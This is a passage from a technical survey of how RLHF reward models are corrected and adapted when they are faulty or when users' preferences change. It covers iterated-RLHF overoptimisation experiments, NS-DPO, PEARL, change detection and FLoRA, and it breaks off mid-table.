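Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the policy tries. Suppose months of training on the faulty reward model have left the manager's assistant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a short summary. A batch of 1,000 summaries then has about a 90% chance of containing no short ones, which would leave the corrected reward model with no short summary to give a high score. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that a policy that gives the best response a low probability may never produce it if training relies only on the policy's own randomness.

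The lack of variety affects the reward model too. If the manager's new comparisons all use summaries from the current policy, she chooses only between long summaries, and the reward model learns little about short ones.

Researchers usually measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

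Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the current one, and the average is over responses y that the current policy writes to a prompt x. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is 0. If the assistant began by writing long and short summaries equally often and now writes long ones 90% of the time, the divergence in length alone is 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If it always writes long ones, the divergence is 0.69. For full text the divergence adds up over every token, so it can reach hundreds of nats. (It is a distance only in a loose sense, because swapping the two policies gives a different number.)

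Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log ratio from the reward as a penalty. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that such a penalty limits how far the policy drifts but does not repair a reward model that is out of date or exploitable.

### Four rounds of correction with a known objective

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies whether repeatedly correcting the reward model also repairs the policy. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, already trained to follow instructions. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of people.

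In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained a policy on it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they checked for overoptimisation by using both the new reward model and the gold model to score the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions.

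The KL penalty in the experiment was very weak. At a divergence of 200 nats, it lowers the reward by only 0.02, and in the Bradley–Terry formula a reward gap of 0.02 moves a predicted preference from 50% to 50.5%. The penalty therefore did little to constrain the policy, and the experiment mostly shows what better reward models can do without one.

The researchers varied three parts of the procedure and ran most versions with eight random seeds.

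| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only, a same-sized sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling everything worked best |
| Reward model | Newest only, the mean or minimum of all the scores, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small models, but the mean and minimum improved a lot with larger ones |
| Starting policy | The original, the previous round's, or a mixture | The original was the most robust |

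When the researchers pooled the data and restarted from the original policy, the gap between the two models' scores narrowed each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whichever options the researchers chose. In the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from their starting point had negative gold scores. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original stayed above zero at the same distance, however the researchers combined the data.

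Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores. In every round, including the last, the mismatch between the distributions grew again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

The advantage of pooling was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, while the models trained on the newest round or on a sample had 1,000. The model trained on a sample did only slightly better than the one trained on the newest round, so pooling probably helped more by adding data than by including data about older policies.

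Combining reward models instead of data would avoid retraining on a growing dataset. Averaging the scores or weights of reward models with 70 million parameters worked no better than using the newest model. By the fourth round, taking the mean or minimum of the scores from models with 160 million parameters worked almost as well as pooling the data.

### Restarting, continuing and interpolating

Restarting from the original policy discards everything learned in earlier rounds, good and bad. According to Wolf and colleagues, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in every round. Continuing from the previous round's policy keeps the improvements along with any damage.

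When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous policy, it overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies restarted from the original improved every round under the same rule for sampling preference data. The researchers attribute the failure to the policy's responses becoming less varied during prolonged training.

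In each version, the policy also wrote the responses used to train the next reward model, which weakens the comparison. The continued policies therefore had both damaged weights and reward models trained on a damaged policy's text. Training a restarted policy and a continued one on the same corrected reward model would separate the two effects.

The third option, linear interpolation towards initialisation (LITI), starts each round between the weights at the start of the previous round and the weights at its end. If θ_k is the starting point in round k and d_k is the change that training made in that round, then

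$$\theta_{k+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_k + \eta\,(\theta_k + d_k) = \theta_k + \eta\, d_k$$

An η of 0 is a full restart and an η of 1 is full continuation. With η at 0.5, half of every change carries over into the starting weights and stays there for all later rounds unless new training reverses it.

On average, the gold scores of interpolated policies improved steadily from round to round but stayed below those of restarted policies. Runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. The formula may explain why, since half of a very harmful change can still be too much. The KL penalty for interpolated policies also measures distance from the new starting point, so it slightly penalises them for moving away from any remaining damage. Interpolation did much better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it could match or overtake restarting after more rounds.

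All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the gold model is only a stand-in for people. Because its preferences never change, the experiment tests recovery from a reward model's errors but does not test how a policy follows a user who has changed her mind. With such a user, pooling all the data would keep training the reward model on her old preferences, and restarting the policy would not fix that.

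### Evidence from 2026

No one appears to have directly replicated this comparison with larger models. The closest later study is *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026). It alternated between updating a reward model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy for 500 short rounds, continuing to train the same policy throughout.

In a small simulation with a known true objective, an ordinary policy first approached the best behaviour and then moved away from it, even though the reward model kept retraining on the policy's latest behaviour. This was more likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true objective, which fits Wolf and colleagues' better results from larger reward models.

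Gauthier and colleagues changed how the policy selects responses to learn from, lowering a response's score when the reward model seems to overrate it. One version estimates the overrating from how the reward model's scores changed in its latest update. On 817 test questions, an AI judge preferred this version's answers 242 times and the ordinary policy's 201 times, and called the rest ties. A version that used the true preferences to find overrated responses won 440 to 256, but developers don't have that information in practice. The study did not test restarts.

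Ackermann and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the case for restarting. They kept training the current policy and, at regular intervals, made it the new reference point for the KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, this raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a gold reward model. It helped two of the other three models and made almost no difference to the third (82.5% before, 82.0% after). In theory, moving the reference point several times leads to the same best policy as using a weaker penalty from the start, but no weaker penalty did as well in practice.

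The training reward model in that experiment never changed, so the experiment involved no correction. Timing may also explain the different results. Ackermann and colleagues found that the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own text if they kept training for a while after the reward levelled off, and they moved the reference point after that. Wolf and colleagues' continued policies had already overoptimised when the next round began. Continuing may therefore work if the policy has not yet overoptimised and fail if it has, though neither study tests this directly. The same may be true of methods that change the reward partway through training, such as Dynalize.

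## Adapting when the objective changes

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling every comparison, but their gold reward model stayed fixed. When a person's preferences change, pooling slows the update. Suppose the manager has judged ten batches of 100 pairs, always choosing the long summary, A, in the first nine batches and the short one, B, in the newest. A Bradley–Terry model whose only input is length, and which counts all 1,000 comparisons equally, will predict a 90% chance that she chooses A.

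A simple remedy is to count old comparisons for less. If each batch gets 0.3 times the weight of the one after it, the weights going back in time are 1, 0.3, 0.09 and so on, and the prediction for B rises to about 70%. But if her preferences had not changed, the same weights would waste most of the data. The effective sample size measures the waste:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

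where w is the weight on each comparison. With a factor of 0.3 it falls from 1,000 to about 186, which more than doubles the random error in the estimate.

| Factor per batch | Prediction for B after one new batch | New batches until B leads | Effective sample if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | 10% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 5 | 918 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 2 | 395 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 1 | 186 |

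The right factor depends on how often her preferences change, which the system usually doesn't know.

### Discounting old comparisons

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, build this kind of weighting into DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on comparisons. Their version, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), needs a date for each comparison and minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x_i)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i' \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i' \mid x_i)}\right)$$

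Here a person preferred response a to response a′ at time t, and T is the present. The expression in the large brackets is the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, and σ turns it into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The factor in front is the only addition to the ordinary DPO loss, and it has no effect when γ is 1. With γ at 0.95, a comparison from 14 steps ago counts about half as much as the newest one.

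Their theory also gives a value for γ:

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{d\,T}}$$

where d is the number of features and B_T is a variation budget, the furthest that the true weights can move in total over the T steps. In one of their simulations, eight weights move a total distance of about 3.1 over 100 steps, so the formula gives a γ of about 0.94. With a real user, nobody knows the budget in advance. Fortunately the choice didn't have to be exact in that simulation, where accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ they tried between 0.5 and 0.97.

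With γ set this way, they prove an upper limit on the reward that the trained policy loses at the present moment (they call this regret, though it is not a sum over time). The limit is of the order of

$$d\,\sqrt{B_T}\;n^{-1/4}$$

for n comparisons, ignoring logarithms. Halving it takes 16 times as much data, whereas the usual rate for a fixed objective, n^(−1/2), needs only four times as much. And this holds only if the budget stays the same. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, the budget grows in proportion to the data and the limit rises instead of falling. The proof also covers only policies built from a weighted sum of known features, not full language models.

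The evidence for language models is experimental. Son and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps, using low-rank adaptation, which updates only a small set of added parameters. One reward model supplied the preferences up to a change point, and another supplied them afterwards. In the hardest version, the two disagreed on every pair and the change came at step 81, so only about a fifth of the training data reflected the current preferences. Ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy on new pairs, and across the experiments it beat the standard methods by up to 20 points. It did better because, with γ at 0.95, the last 20 steps carry about 65% of the total weight.

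Results were similar when the preferences shifted gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO scored above 60%, and the standard methods scored about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, made no real difference.

When preferences did not change, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO, even though a γ of 0.95 cuts the effective sample from 10,000 comparisons to about 3,900. That was probably still enough data for this task. The reduction would matter much more for a single user who gives 50 ratings.

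In one set of experiments, where the preference switched from helpfulness to safety, the researchers calculated γ from the true change point, which a developer would have to estimate. They also compared NS-DPO with a sliding window, which drops data older than a set age. With the best window size, this method eventually matched NS-DPO, but it took more training steps and was more sensitive to the choice of window size.

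### Fast updates from a good starting point

NS-DPO trains once and then freezes the policy, so it can't follow later changes. A household robot needs to react while it is working. BLR-HAC, a method from Newman and colleagues, does this by updating a small linear model after every correction. It had the smallest drop in performance after an unannounced change of preference.

The model has one weight for each pairing of an object with a location. The person picks up an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if the place is wrong. The update is

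$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta - \alpha\left(\phi_h(a_h)\,\phi_r(a_r) - \phi_h(a_h)\,\phi_r(a_c)\right)$$

where a_h is the object, a_r is the robot's choice of location and a_c is the person's. If the robot puts a blue bowl on the top shelf and the person moves it to the bottom one, the weight for bowl and top shelf falls by α and the weight for bowl and bottom shelf rises by α.

When the robot chooses correctly, the two terms cancel and the weights don't change. Unlike refitting a model to pooled data, this update therefore doesn't keep adding evidence for the old preference during a long stable period. The manager's nine batches would have stopped changing the weights once the predictions were right, leaving her much less to undo.

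A linear model with no prior training needs many corrections before it is useful. BLR-HAC therefore trains a transformer on the preferences of 1,000 simulated people and uses it to choose the starting weights for a new person. Before any online updates, BLR-HAC placed 77.1% of objects correctly in the environment with five objects, 67.3% with ten and 41.2% with 25. Starting weights from a simple linear model gave 66.5%, 51.8% and 28.9%.

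After the switch at episode 10, BLR-HAC kept pace with the transformer that kept training in the two smaller environments. The transformer recovered faster in the largest environment, and Newman and colleagues suggest this is because it made better use of the larger amount of data there. The form of the linear model may also contribute. It has 625 weights in the largest environment, and each correction changes two of them, both for the object the person just moved. If the new preference is to keep all the blue dishes low, the linear model has to learn this one dish at a time, while a transformer may learn the pattern across dishes.

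Even the fastest updates come after the system has made a mistake. *PREFER* (2026), which personalises summaries of product reviews, found a similar lag under gradual drift, because feedback arrives only after each interaction.

### Restoring uncertainty where predictions fail

Discounting reduces the weight of all old evidence, including the manager's ratings on factual accuracy, which still hold. PEARL, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's method for choosing among answers from several language models, is designed to revise what it has learned only where its predictions have started to fail.

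PEARL predicts a rating μ for each candidate answer and shows the user one of them. It then compares the user's actual rating r with the prediction and updates a running error for that user:

$$\varepsilon_u \leftarrow 0.3\,\varepsilon_u + 0.7\,|r - \mu|$$

Suppose the running error is 0.1 and a rating then misses the prediction by 0.6. The error jumps to 0.45 after that one rating and to about 0.56 after a second miss of the same size. This number controls exploration, because PEARL picks the answer with the highest value of

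$$\mu_k + 4\,\varepsilon_u\,\sigma_k, \qquad \sigma_k = \sqrt{g_k^\top A^{-1} g_k}$$

where g is a list of 128 numbers that the network computes for this user and this answer, and σ is the uncertainty about answers of that kind. The matrix A accumulates past observations, so σ shrinks for kinds of answer that PEARL has seen often. For a user whose ratings it predicts well, ε is small and PEARL simply picks the answer with the highest predicted rating. For a user it has started to mispredict, it tries answers it is less sure about.

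That isn't enough by itself. If σ has already shrunk almost to zero for the relevant kind of answer, multiplying it by a larger ε has little effect. So when an error exceeds the user's running average, PEARL also adds uncertainty back:

$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\mu)^2\,g\,g^\top$$

The added term affects only answers that resemble the one PEARL got wrong. For example, if PEARL has 100 ratings in the direction of g, g has length 1, and η is at its default of 0.01, an error of 0.6 raises the uncertainty in that direction to what it would have been after about 73 ratings. Uncertainty in perpendicular directions doesn't change. A cap keeps the uncertainty from exceeding its value before any data.

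Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that this is much more efficient than forgetting uniformly. If five of the 128 directions have changed, uniform forgetting has to raise the total uncertainty about 25 times as much to have the same effect on those five. Their comparison on PRISM, the set of 1,500 people's ratings described earlier, agrees on the ranking, though the gaps in reward are much smaller than a factor of 25 might suggest. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the simulation inverted half the users' preferences:

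| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.541 |
| Sliding window, best of three sizes | 0.560 |
| Uniform discounting of A, factor 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Online updates, no exploration | 0.601 |
| Uniform discounting of A, factor 0.999 | 0.614 |
| PEARL without restored uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Full reset of A when average error is high | 0.621 |
| PEARL, restoring after every rating | 0.637 |
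| PEARL | 0.641 |

Picking at random scores 0.542, and always knowing the best answer scores 0.875. PEARL scores 4 points higher than online updates without exploration, and 2.5 of those points come from restoring uncertainty. The condition that triggers the restoration matters much less, since restoring uncertainty after every rating scores only 0.4 points lower. The benefit depends on a large, sudden change. Restoring uncertainty added only 0.2 points when a quarter of the users' preferences flipped, and the same amount when three quarters of the users changed their preferences gradually over three passes through the data and then settled.

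The number of interactions is a bigger concern. After filtering, PRISM has about 3.3 usable interactions per user, so the experiment replayed them ten times, letting PEARL try a different answer to the same prompt on each pass. Real users don't offer those repeated tries. In the first pass, the method without exploration led by 1.3 points when a quarter of the users had flipped. With half flipped, PEARL led by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. PEARL had a clear lead, of 4.7 points, only when three quarters had flipped.

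PEARL's "selective forgetting" is selective only about what to explore. Its predictions come from a network that retrains on the latest 2,000 ratings from all users, whether or not their preferences have changed. Each retraining also rebuilds A, so the restored uncertainty is temporary.

### What the proofs guarantee

The frozen model's score, no better than random choice, fits a result that Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove about models that don't update. Suppose N users arrive at random, and at time T₀ a fraction f of them reverse their preferences, so that each one's best option becomes the worst. A reversed user's new rating for option k is

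$$\tilde r_u(k) = r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r_u(k)$$

A frozen model still recommends the old favourite. Each time it does so, a reversed user loses the difference between their best and worst options, which averages Δ̄ across these users. Each user arrives about (T − T₀)/N times after the change, and there are fN reversed users, so the expected regret is at least

$$f\,(T - T_0)\,\bar\Delta$$

With half the users reversed and an average gap of 0.6, total regret is 300 after 1,000 interactions and 600 after 2,000, and it never levels off.

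The theorem is stated for any policy that relies on a frozen reward model, but its proof covers only policies that always pick the option with the highest predicted reward. Suppose four answers were worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 to a user, and after the reversal they are worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. A frozen policy that picks the highest prediction loses 0.7 each time compared with the best answer. One that picks at random loses 0.375 on average, and one that picks the lowest prediction loses nothing. The stated limit therefore fails for some frozen policies, although regret still grows linearly, at a lower rate, when the policy picks at random.

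Full reversal is also an extreme assumption. If the user's second and third choices swap places, the frozen policy still picks the best answer and has no regret. If a different answer becomes best by a margin of 0.05, regret grows by 0.05 each time instead of 0.7. Regret therefore grows linearly after any lasting change that makes the frozen policy's choice no longer the best, and full reversal makes the slope as steep as possible.

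The experiment supports the general pattern. With half the users reversed, the frozen model averaged 0.541 after both one and ten passes through the data, so its loss per interaction stayed constant. Its score also fell almost linearly as the share of reversed users rose, from 0.664 with none to 0.604 with a quarter, 0.541 with half and 0.480 with three quarters. The pattern held even though this frozen model used some exploration, which the proof excludes.

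*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for assistants that keep a written memory of each user's preferences. When the assistant is confident about what the user wants, nothing prompts it to ask before acting. Without feedback afterwards, it can't detect a change in preferences, and its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of interactions. If the user corrects each mistake and the assistant updates immediately, it makes at most one mistake per change. This limit assumes that every correction reveals the right action and that the assistant interprets it correctly.

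PEARL comes with an upper limit on its regret too, but at the scale of the experiment it has no practical content. For each user whose preferences changed, the main term is of the order of

$$\sqrt{d\,T_u \log(T/\delta)} \approx \sqrt{128 \times 33 \times 11} \approx 215$$

where T_u is the number of interactions with that user, which the calculation puts at about 33, T is the total number of interactions, and δ is the allowed chance that the limit fails. Ratings run from 0 to 1, so a user can't lose more than 33 over 33 interactions, however badly PEARL chooses. A limit of 215 rules nothing out. Even if the constant hidden in "of the order of" is 1, the main term doesn't drop below the largest possible loss until each user has had roughly 1,400 interactions.

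The limit also includes a term for users whose preferences stayed the same, equal to twice PEARL's remaining prediction error for every interaction. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy treat this term as negligible, but in the experiment those users had slightly more regret under PEARL than users whose preferences had flipped. The support for PEARL comes from its experiments, mainly those with large, sudden changes.

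### Inferring the preference from recent examples

A model can also adapt without changing its weights if its input includes examples of what the user recently preferred. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer on comparisons from many people. At test time, the model receives a few comparisons from someone new and predicts that person's next choice.

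They find that choices alone can leave a lasting error, because a choice shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly. Strength shows only in how consistently the person chooses, and consistency barely rises once a preference is already strong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with a reward gap of 4 between two options picks the better one 98.2% of the time, and a gap of 8 raises that only to 99.97%. In their simplified transformer, a single layer applies one fixed linear transformation to the average of the examples, and no such transformation can undo this flattening for every possible person.

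Response times can supply the missing information, since people tend to decide faster when they care more. Sun and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up noisily until it reaches one of two thresholds. If z is 1 when the person chooses the first option and −1 when they choose the second, and t is the time they take, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = 2 \times \text{reward gap}$$

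The average decision takes 0.12 time units with a gap of 4 and 0.06 with a gap of 8. The choices are nearly identical, but the times differ by a factor of two, so the ratio recovers the gap.

In simulations with people unlike those in the training data, response times raised the accuracy of the simplified transformer from 78.3% to 89.1% and that of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4% to 87.5%. For people like those in the training data, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.8% for the simplified transformer and from 92.5% to 90.5% for GPT-2. In real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples from an unfamiliar group, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% with four examples.

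The paper's claim that adaptation from choices alone is fundamentally impossible is too strong, because its proof applies only to the single-layer transformer. Ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's weights from choices alone if it has enough varied comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula holds. Response times are also harder to interpret outside a laboratory. For example, the manager takes longer over a long summary because it takes longer to read, whether or not she likes it.

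More importantly for a changing objective, these tests involve new people rather than one person whose preferences change. The simplified transformer gives every example in its input equal weight. If the input contained the manager's ten batches, nine would still show a preference for long summaries, just as they do in a pooled fit. Someone has to leave out the old examples, or the model has to learn which ones are out of date.

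Large language models don't do this reliably either. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months of conversation for each of 360 users. A user might mention a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, without saying that it had changed their preferences. The model later had to choose the reply that suited the user now, and the wrong options usually included one that suited the user before the event. The researchers kept only hard questions, and the best of 25 models got 52.8% right. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, though only by 2.7 points on average.

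In a follow-up with two newer models, the researchers removed everything except the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history, so the difficulty was not in finding the evidence. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. People could usually infer the change from the event. In a separate check on 60 questions, at least two of three annotators identified the intended new preference 86.7% of the time when they knew the old one and read the conversation about the event.

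### Telling a change from noise or an earlier error

All these methods respond to prediction errors, but an error can have several causes. If the manager complains once that a summary is too long, she may have changed her mind or been in a hurry that morning.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, and volatility, study this problem in human and animal learning. Their model builds on the Kalman filter, which Losey and O'Malley used for noisy corrections. With a term v for how fast the true value changes, the gain is

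$$\alpha = \frac{w + v}{w + v + s}$$

Here w is the learner's current uncertainty and s is the noise in each observation. When w and v are 1 and s is 2, the learner moves halfway towards each new observation. If v rises to 4, it moves 71% of the way. If s rises to 8 instead, it moves only 20% of the way. Change and noise both make observations less predictable, but the learner should move further when there is more change and less far when there is more noise.

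The order of the errors helps to distinguish noise from a change in the objective. If the manager finds the summaries too long on Monday, too short on Tuesday and too long again on Wednesday, that looks like noise. If she finds them too long all week, something has probably changed. Change increases the correlation between one observation and the next, while noise reduces it. Yes-or-no feedback makes the two harder to distinguish because its variance depends only on its average, so the noise can't vary independently of the average.

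A learner that doesn't model both noise and change will mistake one for the other. Simulations in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* show that a learner that doesn't model noise learns faster when noise rises, and one that doesn't model change learns more slowly when change speeds up. PEARL's exploration has the first weakness. If a user's ratings are erratic but their preferences haven't changed, their running error stays high and PEARL keeps experimenting on them. PEARL also responds to a real change after one rating, so a single rating given in a bad mood triggers the same response.

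Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the response. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (2022) offers a method, with theoretical guarantees, for locating sudden changes in a series of comparisons, and notes that there had been little theory for this kind of data. An older method called CUSUM shows the trade-off well. It keeps a running score

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{choice}_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{choice}_t)}\right)$$

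and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the manager used to choose long summaries 73% of the time and may now choose them only 27% of the time. Each short choice adds about 1 to the score and each long choice subtracts about 1. A threshold of 6.9 keeps false alarms at least 1,000 comparisons apart on average, and a real change takes about 15 comparisons to detect. If her preferences were stronger, 90% before and 10% after, it would take about four. If they were weak, 55% and 45%, it would take more than 300, although a mistake about such a weak preference would also cost her less.

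A learner can sometimes adapt well without knowing how many changes to expect. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) study a learner that sees only comparisons between options. They ask when its dynamic regret, measured against the best option at each moment, can stay close to √(KLT), where K is the number of options, L the number of significant shifts and T the number of rounds. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if we know only that one option beats each of the others. An algorithm can guarantee it if preferences are also consistent in strength, which means roughly that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins and at most their sum. The Bradley–Terry formula satisfies both limits, but people's choices may not.

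Outside information can speed up detection. *HorizonBench* also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after a planned life event. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be noise, and the chance that any particular preference changed is probably lower than 17.5%. But if we use 17.5% as the chance that a promotion changed the manager's preferred length, and choices are 73% reliable, one choice of the short option raises the probability to about 36% and a second raises it to about 61%.

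None of these signals shows whether the manager's objective has changed or the reward model was already wrong, because both produce errors in the same direction day after day. To find out, the system has to revisit the manager's old choices, for instance by showing her some of the old pairs again.

A missing feature or context is harder to recognise. In an example from Liang and colleagues, Kate tells her assistant that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day it brings her a Coke, and she says she prefers tea when she is sleepy. She still prefers Coke when she is awake, so the assistant should add a condition rather than replace the old preference. On the third day she is sleepy again but wants coffee, and this time her preference has changed. If she had only pushed the drink away on both days, the assistant couldn't have distinguished a missing condition from a changed preference without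 seeing what she chose when she was awake.

The confidence score that Bobu and colleagues gave their robot has a related weakness. It can stay high when a feature is missing, and it can be low when no feature is missing but the robot's model of how people push is wrong.

Asking users is often the quicker way to learn why their feedback has changed. "Do you want shorter summaries from now on, or just today?" distinguishes a lasting change from a passing one, and "Were the earlier ones too long as well?" checks for an old error. The answers aren't fully reliable, because people misremember what they used to want and the system may have influenced what they want now. Questions also take up the user's time, so the system should ask only when the possible causes call for different updates.

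## Keeping the preferences that have not changed

Once the system has detected that the manager now wants short summaries, it has to update the reward model without losing what she taught it about accuracy and tone. Her new comparisons may all be about length, and training on those alone would not penalise the reward model for getting accuracy wrong. If the reward model is a weighted sum, the weight on accuracy changes only when the two summaries in a pair differ in accuracy, but a neural network uses the same weights for all the preferences, so learning one can change the scores for the others.

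### How a robot forgets to close a drawer

In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to close a drawer. They then fine-tuned all the weights of its reward model on 200 comparisons from a simulated user who wanted the robot to close the drawer from the right. The fine-tuned model gave high scores only in a narrow range of situations. A policy trained on this model learns to avoid the left side of the drawer, but may push the table from the right and leave the drawer open. The researchers call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

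The new comparisons can't prevent the reward model from losing its preference for closing the drawer if both clips in each pair show the drawer closing. Suppose the old model gave 5 for closing the drawer from either side and 0 for leaving it open. One possible update adds 2 for being on the right, so closing from the right scores 7 and closing from the left scores 5. Another gives 2 for anything done on the right and 0 for everything else. Both updates assign a probability of 88% to the user's choice in each new comparison, but under the second, the robot scores as much for waiting on the right as for closing the drawer from there.

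Fine-tuning can also change a reward model too little. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained first on demonstrations and then on comparisons. When training switched to comparisons, the gradient fell to near zero and the model almost stopped changing. A model that learned a separate term to add to the same starting reward did much better.

### Freezing the weights and learning an addition

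Marta and colleagues' remedy, FLoRA, also learns an addition, but inside the network. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the technique with which Son and colleagues trained a language model on changing preferences. FLoRA first freezes the weights W₀ of the original reward model. It then attaches two small matrices, A and B, to each hidden layer and trains only these on the new comparisons. The layer's output for an input x is the sum of the old part and the new one:

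$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

The rank r sets the size of the addition and α sets its strength. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted model gives the same scores as the original. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W₀ has 65,536 weights, while A and B together have 8,192 at the rank of 16 used in the tests. A compresses the 256 inputs into 16 numbers, and the addition depends only on those numbers. This makes it harder to fit a few hundred noisy comparisons by changing scores everywhere.

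The scores can still change when the weights are frozen, because the addition applies in every situation and can lower the score for closing the drawer. In tests on a simulated cheetah, a larger α made it show more of the new style and do less of the original task, so developers can at least adjust the balance with one number.

### What FLoRA gains and loses

Marta and colleagues compared FLoRA with full fine-tuning and two other methods, SURF and co-training. SURF, an earlier method, gets more training data from limited feedback by cropping clips and by labelling new pairs with the reward model's own confident predictions. Co-training fine-tunes on both the original and new comparisons, so it needs the old dataset. All four methods used PEBBLE to train their policies. The table gives average returns over five runs, first for the original task and then for the new style. Higher is better,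 and 0 is the best possible style score in the drawer and button tasks.

| Task and new comparisons | FLoRA | SURF | Co-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 200 | 3,576 / −94 | 3,506 / −126 | 2,432 / −29 | 2,971 / −18 |
| Drawer, 400 | 4,622 / −3.9 | 4,203 / −1.0 | 3,663 / −3.0 | 3,412 / −10.7 |
| Button, 200 | 1,044 / −13 | 738 / −21 | 1,035 / −4.9 | 210 / −22 |
| Walker, 50 | 482 / 633 | 577 / 775 | 561 / 826 | 328 / 722 |
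| Walker, 100 | 686 / 917 | 632 / 856 | 622 / 916 | 333 / 864 |

With 200 comparisons in the drawer task, FLoRA kept more of the original task than fine-tuning but learned much less of the new style. With 400, it did better on both. In the walker task, a two-legged figure had to raise its body as it walked. With 50 comparisons, SURF and co-training scored higher than FLoRA on both measures.

FLoRA had the highest original-task return in eight of the 12 combinations of task and number of comparisons and tied for it in a ninth, but it had the highest style return in only two. Fine-tuning had the lowest original-task return in 11. Marta and colleagues also add the two returns and report an average advantage of 19.46% for FLoRA. But in the drawer task, the original returns are in the thousands and the style penalties never exceed 126, so the sum barely reflects the new preference.

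Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. In the drawer task with 200 comparisons, FLoRA's original-task return was 3,576 ± 927 and fine-tuning's was 2,971 ± 854. The forgetting is clearer in the button task, where FLoRA's return was 1,044 ± 449 and fine-tuning's was 210 ± 45. Using FLoRA and SURF together gave a higher original-task return than either method alone in all 12 combinations, so the two seem to help in different ways.

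The researchers tested the reward models directly by measuring the EPIC distance between each adapted reward and the original one in the drawer task. FLoRA's was the smallest at 0.216, followed by SURF at 0.257, co-training at 0.311 and fine-tuning at 0.327. The distances for FLoRA and fine-tuning correspond to correlations with the original reward of about 0.91 and 0.79. A reward model that ignored the new comparisons would have a distance of 0, so a small distance isn't a success in itself.

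The team then transferred policies from simulation to two real robots. Spot, a four-legged robot, had learned to follow a person from any direction and then received 100 comparisons in favour of staying on one side.

| Spot, 20 runs per method | FLoRA | SURF | Fine-tuning |
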